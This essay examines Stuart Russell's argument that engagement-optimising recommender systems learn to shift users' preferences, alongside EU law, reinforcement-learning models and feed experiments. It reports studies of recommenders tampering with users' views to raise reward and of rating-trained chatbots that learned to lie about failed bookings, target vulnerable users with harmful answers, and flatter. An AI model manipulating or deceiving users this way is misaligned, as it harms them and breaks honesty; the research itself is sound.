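# EU bans on algorithmic manipulation and Human Compatible's critique of recommender systems

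## The book's claim, and how feeds and the two EU laws work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user of a service sees. Users see the result as a feed, such as the column of posts on Facebook or X, the queue of clips on TikTok, or the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Most companies that run feeds want them to raise engagement (measured user activity such as clicks, likes and viewing time) because more engagement lets them sell more advertising. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, that a feed built to maximise clicks learns to change its users' preferences to make the users easier to predict. Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the best-selling textbook on AI.

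The European Union has since adopted two laws related to the same concern. The AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and the Digital Services Act imposes duties on online platforms, including some that apply to their recommender systems. Russell's passage is so short that readers have interpreted it in several ways, and whether either law covers what he described depends on the interpretation.

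### How a feed picks what to show

Designs differ between companies, but large feeds mostly follow the same four steps. The system first narrows millions of posts to a few hundred candidates using quick rules of thumb, such as choosing posts from accounts the user follows, posts that people with similar histories liked, and posts that are popular that day. A statistical model then estimates how this user would react to each candidate, including the chance of a like or a comment and the likely number of seconds spent watching. A formula combines those estimates into a single ranking score, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. The system then records what the user did, and engineers use those records to retrain the model.

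People at the company choose how many points each user action is worth. Suppose they count a like as 1 point, a comment as 10 and each second of viewing as 0.01. A cooking clip with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and 40 expected seconds of viewing scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. A political rant with a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a comment and 30 expected seconds scores 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.95. The rant ranks higher because comments are worth 10 points, even though the user is less likely to like it and will probably watch it for less time.

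Much of this relies on implicit signals, which the company infers from behaviour such as viewing time. Explicit signals, such as a user pressing a "not interested" button, are scarcer. The two can conflict. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of X, which found that the site's "For You" feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

Zhang, who studies recommender systems at Indiana University, describes a continuous feedback loop in which predictions produce recommendations, people consume them and react, and the reactions improve the next recommendations. Such a loop can change what people like even if nothing in the system rewards changing it. For example, someone who lingers on one angry video might get five more, and after a month of them have a taste for angry videos. Researchers at Facebook (2021) built a theoretical model of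 when such loops amplify preferences that harm the user.

Russell's argument needs one more idea, reinforcement learning. This is the kind of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to repeat the actions that paid. As Quanta Magazine explains it, the reward might be the score in a video game. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the technical version: designers supply a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. For a feed, the reward could be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an item, given what the system knows about the user so far. The discount factor, usually written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that the system maximises

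r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the item on the screen now and the rest come from later items.

If γ is zero, only the immediate response matters, and the system does short-horizon optimisation. If γ is close to one, the total response over many later steps matters, which is long-horizon optimisation. Suppose item A has a 30% chance of a click and doesn't change the user, who then clicks on 30% of later items. Item B has only a 10% chance of a click, but a user who has seen it clicks on 40% of later items. A short-horizon system shows A because it is more likely to get a click now. With γ at 0.9, the later steps together count nine times as much as the present one, so A is worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.0 and B is worth 0.1 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.7. The long-horizon system therefore shows B. The reward does not depend on why the later clicks went up, so it is the same whether the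 user discovered a hobby or became a different sort of person.

The basic four-step feed has a short horizon because its model predicts reactions to the current item. Companies can lengthen the horizon by predicting a later outcome, such as whether the user will come back tomorrow, or by using reinforcement learning.

### The click-through argument

The passage takes up a few lines of the book's first chapter. Russell offers it as a small foretaste of what goes wrong when a machine pursues the wrong objective. One might think, he writes, that the way to get clicks is to present what the user likes to click on. His answer is that the solution is instead to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Spelled out, with one step that he leaves implicit (the third), the argument runs like this:

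1. The algorithm behind a feed works to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items it presents.
2. Users who are easier to predict yield more clicks, because the feed can give them items they are likely to click on.
3. What the feed shows can change what users want.
4. An algorithm that learns to maximise a reward will learn to alter its environment, here the user's mind, wherever that raises the reward.
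5. So the algorithm learns to change users' preferences to make them more predictable.
6. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the change often runs towards extremes.

Russell's opening premise is a simplification, as he acknowledges with the word "typically". Quanta Magazine, for instance, describes YouTube's aim as viewing time. The simplification matters little, because the rest of the argument works for any measure of engagement.

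Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because a predictable user may not click much. A user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Russell needs a case like that of a woman who wants politics on half her visits and cooking on the other half, when the feed cannot detect which. She clicks on 80% of the items that suit her mood and 20% of those that don't, so whatever the feed shows, it gets a click half the time. If she came to want politics on every visit, the feed could get a click 80% of the time by showing it, even though she would be no more likely to click on an item that suits her mood. The gain comes entirely from the loss of variety in what she wants. That seems right, but nothing in the example requires the politics to be extreme, or requires her to end up wanting only politics rather than only cooking.

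The sixth step therefore needs its own support. Russell offers a half-joke, that it is hard to picture the articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. The step is an empirical claim about people, and it could be false even if the rest of the argument is right. In that case, feeds would produce narrow users rather than radical ones.

The later chapters of *Human Compatible* treat the third premise more carefully than the first chapter does. Chapter 9 separates preference change from what Russell calls preference update, where a person who was unsure learns more about what they already wanted. Somebody who discovers pottery videos and loves them may only have updated. Russell's argument is about induced preference shifts, which are changes in what a user wants caused by the recommender's choices. An update and an induced shift can look identical from the outside, because in both cases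 the person now clicks on pottery.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Russell says the algorithm behaves "like any rational entity", but whether a particular algorithm does so depends on how engineers trained it. Training that counts only the next click does not reward a system for giving up a click today to make the user more pliable next month. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes the narrower claim that systems trained by long-horizon optimisation have direct incentives to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

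After describing the incentive, Russell lists the consequences, among them the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, and concedes only that the code had some human help. The passage makes three claims that need quite different evidence. The first, that the incentive exists, is a matter of mathematics and simulation. The second, that deployed systems act on it, is about particular companies' software, and settling it requires knowing what objective the engineers set, over what horizon, and what the trained system then did. The third, that feeds have harmed society, is a claim for social science. It could be true even if the other two were false, since a simple feedback loop or a surplus of inflammatory posts might do the damage without any incentive to change anyone. The incentive could also be real but have no effect, if people are so hard to change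 that changing them would not improve a system's results.

Journalists have tended to conflate what a system recommends, how that affects users' preferences, and why the system makes those recommendations. A Quanta Magazine article describes a researcher who watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, after which YouTube offered her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She also found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. The article then says that the algorithm has been helping to radicalise people. But her story shows only what YouTube offered her, not that her preferences changed, let alone that the system offered the videos because changing her preferences would serve its objective.

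### A sceptic's question

Zach Groff, posting as zdgroff (2021), raised this doubt in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. He reasoned that making a person more predictable is hard, so for the algorithms of the day any gain from it would be lost in the noise and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already click on. He also distinguished information from preferences. A feed that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel makes their later clicks easier to predict by informing them, without necessarily changing what they want.

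The point about size is easy to check against items A and B. Showing B lost 0.2 of a click immediately but gained 0.1 of a click at every later step, which more than made up for the loss. Had B raised the later rate only from 30% to 31%, it would have been worth 0.1 + 9 × 0.31 = 2.89, less than A's 3.0, and even the long-horizon system would have shown A and not changed the user. So Groff's objection depends on the size of the effect, which somebody could in principle measure. The part about noise seems weaker to me than it did to him, because a platform with a billion users can average away much of it.

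In the most forceful reply, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising algorithm shows it to them, and seeing it makes them more extreme, in a self-reinforcing cycle. Groff said he favoured that explanation too and could not work out why Russell had rejected it. Another commenter, nora, defended Russell, arguing that the pressure towards changing users is strong if human preferences are malleable in this way and the algorithms are powerful enough to detect it. She thought both conditions probably held. Sam Clarke objected to saying that algorithms radicalise people "intentionally", since training just keeps whichever model scores best, and changing users may be a good way to score well.

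In reply, reallyeli suggested dropping the word "intentionally" and asked whether training would select a model that showed less extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would not, because extreme content also wins clicks in the short term. If that is right, Russell's incentive and the simple story lead to the same recommendations, and you cannot distinguish them by looking at a feed. A test would have to offer the algorithm a choice between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on but that makes those who do more polarised. If it picked the second, it would be giving up clicks now for a changed user later. Groff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender and not another, keeping both in the same surroundings, and checking whether the first became more predictable. That would test whether feeds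 change people, but it would not explain why.

The closest evidence anyone produced about deployed systems was a 2018 paper from Facebook. A commenter called Flodorner pointed out that the company had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, using a method that accounts for later rewards rather than only the immediate response. Reading the paper made Flodorner much more worried, though Flodorner noted that it leaves unclear whether a simpler method would have worked as well. The paper shows that a large platform had tried the kind of training that premise 4 needs, but not that any user's preferences changed.

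Ozzie Gooen argued that partisan news channels seem to change people, so an algorithm that steers people to those channels changes them too. He added that information and preferences are hard to separate anyway, as with views on abortion. Groff replied that most of the evidence about news channels was anecdotal, and that such channels work by long exposure. Gooen conceded that his account was fairly different from Russell's. It needs no new mechanism, because the algorithm only delivers partisan news to people faster.

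### What the book proposed

Russell's main remedy applies to AI in general, not only to social media. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He wants machines instead to pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and therefore to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. Quanta Magazine retells his example of a robot deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Asking her first is worth more than booking straight away, because she will veto the bad cases. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking raises the average to 18. Applied to a feed, this would presumably mean treating a click as one piece of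 evidence about what the user wants, and asking when the evidence is thin.

This alone does not deal with a machine that changes what its user wants. Russell acknowledges this in his 2022 essay, which lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems. One question is whether a machine built in 2022 should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those she will have in 2035. The machine might also subtly influence the environment to gradually shift her preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

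Chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* takes up that problem and refers back to the click-through passage. Russell thinks a useful machine cannot avoid altering people's preferences, because it changes their experiences and every experience alters preferences. He suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. Many people would accept being changed by travel, or by joining a lively intellectual community, without knowing in advance which way the change would go. Few would say the same of a process tuned for clicks, though this last comparison extends his argument and is not a finding. He adds that a better understanding of how preferences form would help designers avoid "accidental and undesirable" changes of the sort he attributes to social media, whose engineers, on his account, did not set out to change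 anybody.

The "right to mental security" in chapter 4 of *Human Compatible* is a right to live in a largely true information environment, and it does not offer a legal remedy for the problem the click-through passage describes. Its accompanying measures target falsehood: professional standards for fact-checkers, disincentives for spreading false information, penalties for fabricated recordings of real people, and an option to see only sources that subscribe to a code of truthfulness. A feed could meet all of these and still work as the click-through passage describes, by serving only accurate articles in whatever order made its readers narrower. A few pages earlier, Russell does mention feeds, but with a different emphasis. He describes systems that tailor messages to a person, track whether the person reads them and for how long, and so learn to influence what that person believes.

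*Human Compatible* predicts, in its last chapter, rules that prohibit designs which "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior". This sentence is the closest the book comes to a ban. Russell doesn't define manipulation or give a test for it. A page earlier, he warns that a regulation requiring AI systems to be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight because the terms lack precise meanings. One could fairly make the same complaint about his own sentence.

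### The two laws

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI systems in every sector and sorts them by risk. Most uses carry few duties or none, high-risk uses carry many, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Two of these prohibitions, together called the Article 5 ban here, matter for feeds: Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause harm, and Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses, Article 5 prohibits practices, not technologies, so recommender systems are not illegal in themselves. The ban applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the ban can apply to platforms, which generally build their recommenders for themselves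 and never sell them.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities to enforce the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the result highly fragmented. In Ireland, for example, where several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters, a bill of February 2026 would split the Article 5 prohibitions among several bodies. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would enforce some of them for online platforms. As of that month, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The European Commission has issued non-binding guidance on the prohibitions (the Guidelines) to help authorities, publishing a draft in February 2025 and adopting it in July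 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, whether or not they use AI. It covers internet access providers, hosting services, marketplaces, social networks and search engines, and its duties increase with a service's reach. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. All platforms must explain how their recommender systems work. Very large ones must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Commission supervises the very large platforms and has sole authority over their extra duties. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.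 The first very large platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and the Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

Under the Guidelines, the prohibitions of the AI Act and the duties of the Digital Services Act both apply when a platform embeds an AI system in its service. A national authority can therefore review a very large platform's feed under the AI Act, and the Commission can review the same feed under the Digital Services Act.

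## When a feed gains by changing its users

Russell's click-through argument requires a feed to give up clicks now and regain them later from a user it has changed. Whether the feed is rewarded for this depends on how many of the later clicks count toward the training objective.

Suppose a feed can show either moderate or polarising items to a user with no strong political views. She clicks on a moderate item with probability 0.5 and on a polarising item with probability 0.4. Each polarising item also has a 0.2 chance of permanently converting her, after which she clicks on polarising items with probability 0.8.

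A short-horizon click predictor compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the moderate item on every visit. The 0.2 does not affect its choice, because a conversion changes only later clicks and the system predicts only the current one. It therefore has no incentive to change her, however good its predictions are.

A long-horizon system adds up clicks over many items. Always showing moderate items earns 0.5T clicks on average over T items. If the feed always shows polarising items, the user is still unconverted at item t with probability 0.8^(t−1), so that item earns 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8^(t−1) clicks on average. The total over T items is 0.8T − 2(1 − 0.8^T).

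| Items shown (T) | Always moderate | Always polarising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.21 |

The polarising feed trails in total clicks for the first three items, is slightly ahead after the fourth and is well ahead by the tenth. A feed that could detect at once whether she had converted would do better still. Showing a polarising item loses 0.1 of a click now but brings a 0.2 chance of 0.3 extra clicks on every later item. That is an expected gain of 0.06 clicks per later item, which outweighs the loss if at least two more items follow. With three items in all, such a feed would open with a polarising one, return to moderate ones if she had not converted, and earn an average of 1.52 clicks, compared with 1.50 for the moderate feed.

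These numbers are invented, and a one-in-five chance of converting somebody with a single post is unrealistically high. If the chance were one in a thousand, showing a polarising item would increase total clicks only if more than 333 items followed it. At thirty seconds a clip, that is under three hours of viewing. Small effects like those Groff had in mind can therefore still increase total clicks if the horizon is long enough. The example also assumes that converted users click more. If they clicked on polarising items half the time, converting them would never increase total clicks.

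Reinforcement learning states the same trade in general form. Written out in full, the expected discounted sum of rewards that the system maximises is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the user's state at step t, and aₜ is the item that the policy π picks in that state. E is the average over possible outcomes, where the user moves to her next state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The incentive to change users comes from P, which describes how a person changes after seeing an item. A short-horizon system picks aₜ to maximise only E[r(sₜ, aₜ)], so P doesn't affect its choice. In the example, polarising the user yields more total reward whenever γ exceeds 0.625. With γ at 0.9 and no fixed end, the total is 6.57 with polarising and 5.00 without.

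### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) worked out what it would mean for a real recommender to learn "user tampering", which is manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations to maximise long-term engagement.

In their model, a feed can observe a user's clicks but not her preferences. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The feed's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article, about federal politics, because the next click depends partly on the user's preferences. Reading can change those preferences, so a recommendation can affect what the user later prefers, and through that her later clicks and the reward.

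Tampering is "learnable", in their terms, if the system can raise its reward along that path. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its trained policy picks a different item from the one it would have picked after the same training in a world where recommendations did not change preferences. The second definition is demanding because it requires a comparison policy that can be trained in a simulation but not on real people.

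Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations per session from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It served five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Users who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on posts from their own, a much simplified version of an effect that other researchers had reported on social media. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They chose the basic version over the deep-learning one common in industry because mathematicians have proved that it converges to the best policy.

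With left-wing users, the trained feed showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of a session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, even though a strongly left-wing user would at first click on only one in ten of them. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts and got clicks from a user who was now further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the simulated posts could not polarise, got posts they liked.

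The forum debate over Russell's claim had stalled on how to tell the incentive he described from plain pandering. The two can be distinguished here because a feed that pandered would have had no reason to keep showing right-wing posts to a user who ignored them. The result also makes auditing harder, since an auditor who sampled only the second quarter of the session would find a left-wing user seeing plenty of right-wing posts and might well conclude that the feed was balanced.

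The size of the feed's gain is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of a session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This policy earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a safer one would have done about as well. But the random recommendations also exposed users to opposing posts and polarised some of them by accident, so the comparison does not cleanly measure what a feed earns without tampering. The feed could also train repeatedly on the same five users, reset to their original opinions each time, which no platform can do. Kasirzadeh and Evans say the simulation shows that tampering can happen, but is less informative about how it would look in a real system.

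Sparr's 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on an earlier version of their paper and examined the case where someone deliberately rewards the manipulation.

### How model selection can bring the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that, if long horizons create the incentive to change users, keeping the horizon short is a fragile cure. The paper distinguishes between incentives that are present and those that are revealed. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. In a short-horizon feed, the incentive to change users can be present but hidden, and a change elsewhere in the training process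 may reveal it.

Choosing between models is one such change. Suppose a company has two short-horizon click predictors, one with a flaw that makes it overrate polarising items. The flawed model gets fewer clicks on the first item, 0.4 against 0.5 per user, but more over ten items, 6.21 against 5.00. If the company compares clicks per user over ten items, it keeps the flawed model. That comparison includes the clicks gained after users' views change, even though neither model predicts that far ahead and the engineers need not know about the change.

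Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many models and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In one test, a model repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which subtracted half a point from the current round and added a full point to the next. A model trained only on the current round should never choose that move. Models almost never did without the selection step, but they often did when selection operated on large populations.

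Selection over several rounds does not fully explain why models gave up immediate reward for a bonus in the next round. They also did so when selection took place after every round, and in some runs with no selection at all. In three of five runs of Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, the model made this move 80–90% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a model that makes the move now probably made it last round too, so the move tends to coincide with the bonus from last round and looks better than it is. The model had no information about its previous move. A feed lacks similar information wherever its records fail to capture how its earlier recommendations affected a person.

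They then simulated a news feed in which every article shown raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Selection made the feed's predictions accurate sooner. It also moved readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. Among models with the same accuracy, selection produced more drift above about 60% accuracy and less below it. This suggests that a model must predict fairly well before it can gain from changing its audience.

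Russell had in mind a feed that changes what individual people want, but a feed can also make its audience more predictable by driving away the people it predicts badly. Some of the drift comes from these departures, and the company would see the same rise in accuracy either way.

The proposed remedy was to keep rotating models between copies of the environment, so that no model benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

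### Feedback loops without an incentive

A feed with no incentive to change people can still change them. Suppose engineers have the short-horizon predictor, which normally selects moderate items, show a polarising item one time in twenty to collect data. Each item then carries a 1% chance of converting the user, and after 100 items about 63% of users have converted. The predictor learns that converted users click on polarising items 80% of the time and shows them little else. The conversions were a by-product of gathering data, and the objective would have been the same without them.

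Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, gave such loops a mathematical form. They represent a person's preferences as an arrow p of length one and each item as another arrow q, so that the product p·q measures how much the person likes the item. After each item, the preferences become

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length one, where η sets how impressionable the person is. Somebody who likes an item moves towards it, and somebody who dislikes it moves away. Now show one item over and over to a person who half likes it, with p·q at 0.5 and η at 0.1. Her liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. The recommender in this case doesn't predict, learn or plan anything. It repeats itself, and in the model this is close to the best way of getting high ratings.

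The model assumes that people shown things they like come to like them more, but real people may get bored instead. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that they do. They also prove that a recommender can keep a person's preferences nearly constant by mixing items in the right proportions, provided the catalogue is varied enough. So even if preferences tend to narrow, a designer who wanted to prevent it often could.

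A feed can also narrow while its users' tastes stay the same. A model that learns from logs has data only on reactions to what earlier versions showed. Unless it corrects for this, in the simplest case it shows each item in proportion to the item's reward times how often the old system showed it. If the old system showed clip A 90% of the time and clip B 10%, and users like B twice as much, the new system still shows A 82% of the time. When YouTube engineers corrected for this "rich get richer" effect, the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos nearly tripled (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*).

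Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation distinguishes an incentive to change users from a loop. If a feed that had gained by changing people were retrained in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences, it would treat the same user differently. A feed caught in a loop would treat her as before, though fewer users would drift into the state where it shows them only one kind of content. Shortening the training horizon can therefore address an incentive but not a loop. This fits the simulations of Carroll and colleagues, in which long-horizon training drove users' preferences towards one spot and short-horizon training pushed them the same way, though less far.

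### What deployed feeds optimise

The usual commercial design still begins with short-horizon predictions. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou as combining predicted reactions in a hand-built formula and tuning its weights by automated search. The choice of weights can give such a system a longer horizon than its predictions have. If the company scores each set of weights on whether users come back the following week, the search has the same role as Krueger's selection step.

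YouTube has published the clearest record of going beyond that. The system that Chen and colleagues described used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to pick candidate videos. It credited each recommendation with the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. A separate model then ranked these candidates together with those from other sources, so the system did not alone determine what users saw. Its headline result, a 0.85% rise in viewing time, came from accounting for YouTube showing several videos at once. Both groups in that experiment had the same reward, so the figure does not measure what the long horizon contributed. Another live test on YouTube, published in 2019, did find that long-horizon recommendations produced more engagement than short-horizon ones.

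By 2024 long-horizon optimisation had reached YouTube's final ranking. The Learned Ranking Function, which the company had fully launched, orders videos by

[click ÷ (click + abandon)] × lift

where "click" and "abandon" are the chances that the user clicks on the video or gives up on the list when she comes to it. "Lift" is the difference between the total later reward if she clicks and the total later reward if she gives up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of abandonment and a lift of 4 scores 2.0. One with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of abandonment and a lift of 2 scores 1.6. The first ranks higher although users are half as likely to click on it, which is the kind of trade that the worked example turns on. Nothing in the formula separates a lift that comes from a good video from one that comes from a changed viewer.

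*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), published by Meta, applies the approach to advertising. Systems that auction advertising slots typically choose items by immediate expected return, and the paper's method shifts them towards items with higher long-term engagement.

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning do not always optimise for the long term, however. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that OneRec, Kuaishou's much-noticed recommender, learns to agree with a ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward. If the ranking model predicts immediate reactions, the recommender in effect does too. The team, writing from the Russian social network VK in July 2026, still describe immediate signals such as clicks as the typical target.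 Their own music recommender looks ahead over a session, with γ at 0.9, and earns one point for a like and up to a tenth of a point for listening to the end. They tested it on recorded data, not on live users.

YouTube has meanwhile automated the choice of what to optimise. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, report that the ranking model on its video watch page learns by reinforcement from rewards built on whole sessions. Around it, the company runs agents based on Gemini, Google's language model, which rewrite parts of the recommender, including the reward itself. A fast loop tries out changes on recorded data, and a slow loop tests the best of them on live users and ranks them by delayed business metrics. In symbols, the slow loop looks for

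Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

where Φ is a configuration of the system, θ*(Φ) is the model that results from training under it, and M is the business metric. One agent devised a new reward with a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. It raised the main metric for that page by 0.17%. Another change, to four settings of the reward, came out of the slow loop alone and added 0.21%. Human engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. Other companies are building similar systems, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists several in what it calls a growing body of work.

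This is Krueger's outer loop on one of the world's largest feeds. It will favour any configuration that raises the metric during a test, even if it does so by changing what users want. It is unclear whether this has ever happened. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, and the roughly one hundred signals available for the reward include survey answers as well as viewing time. They do not name the metrics that decide which version wins. Gains of a fifth of a percent could easily come from better recommendations alone.

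YouTube, at least, uses the kind of training that Russell's premise 4 requires, but the published horizons are only hours or a session. Training over such a horizon could reward a change in users that takes hold within an evening. It would mostly miss a slow drift over months, unless the company selects models on metrics that cover months.

### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Language models have since provided a more vivid case, because a chatbot can write whatever earns approval, while a feed can only choose among existing items. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of users rewarded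 harmful answers, a model learned to identify those users and gave harmful answers only to them. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The chatbots didn't need to optimize over a long horizon to learn any of this. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, since a chatbot can influence a user before she gives her rating. A milder problem appeared with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people excessively. OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

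## What experiments on real feeds have found

Experiments on people are needed to find out whether feeds change their users, because a simulation can only show that a feed would gain by doing so. Researchers have run several large experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and have tested YouTube's recommendations on a copy of the site. Most of these experiments bear on the third premise of Russell's click-through argument, that what a feed shows can change what users want. They suggest that feeds can shift opinions, usually slightly, but leave much of the rest of his argument untested.

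### Behaviour, attitudes and preferences

Behaviour is what people do on a site, such as what they click, how long they stay and which accounts they follow. Attitudes are what they say in surveys about an issue, a politician or a party. Preferences are what they want, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers either infer preferences from behaviour (revealed preferences) or ask people about them (stated preferences).

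A person's behaviour, preferences and attitudes can each change without the others. Someone whose feed fills up with conservative videos will watch more of them even if she picks at random, so her behaviour changes while her preferences stay the same. She might also come to dislike the other party more but keep clicking on the same things. Russell's argument is about a change in preferences that makes a person's clicks easier to predict. Most of the experiments instead measured attitudes, particularly affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about his claim.

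Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular page. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, but position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought a post was. Participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. A platform that measured only clicks could easily mistake the effect of position for a difference in taste.

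Most of the experiments report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another to begin with. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about 4% of other people.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give a randomly chosen part of their sample a chronological feed, newest posts first, instead of the default one. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university, reports that the sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and that the test ran from October to December 2020.

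People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. The drop in time spent suggests that Meta's algorithm was good at raising engagement, which fits Russell's first premise. The lack of a detected effect on attitudes counts against his third premise, at least if three months without the algorithm is long enough to undo any earlier effect.

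Other experiments in the same collaboration had similar results. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists companion papers in which researchers removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

Meta had brought in emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and other critics argued in 2024 that these measures had reduced the misinformation in the comparison group's default feeds. If so, the experiment partly compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. The objection applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy sources, because the everyday algorithm might have shown more of them. The null result on attitudes also might not hold for Facebook's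 ordinary feed.

An experiment on X suggests that turning an algorithm off may not reverse the effects of having turned it on, which would be another reason for the null result. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested switching in both directions.

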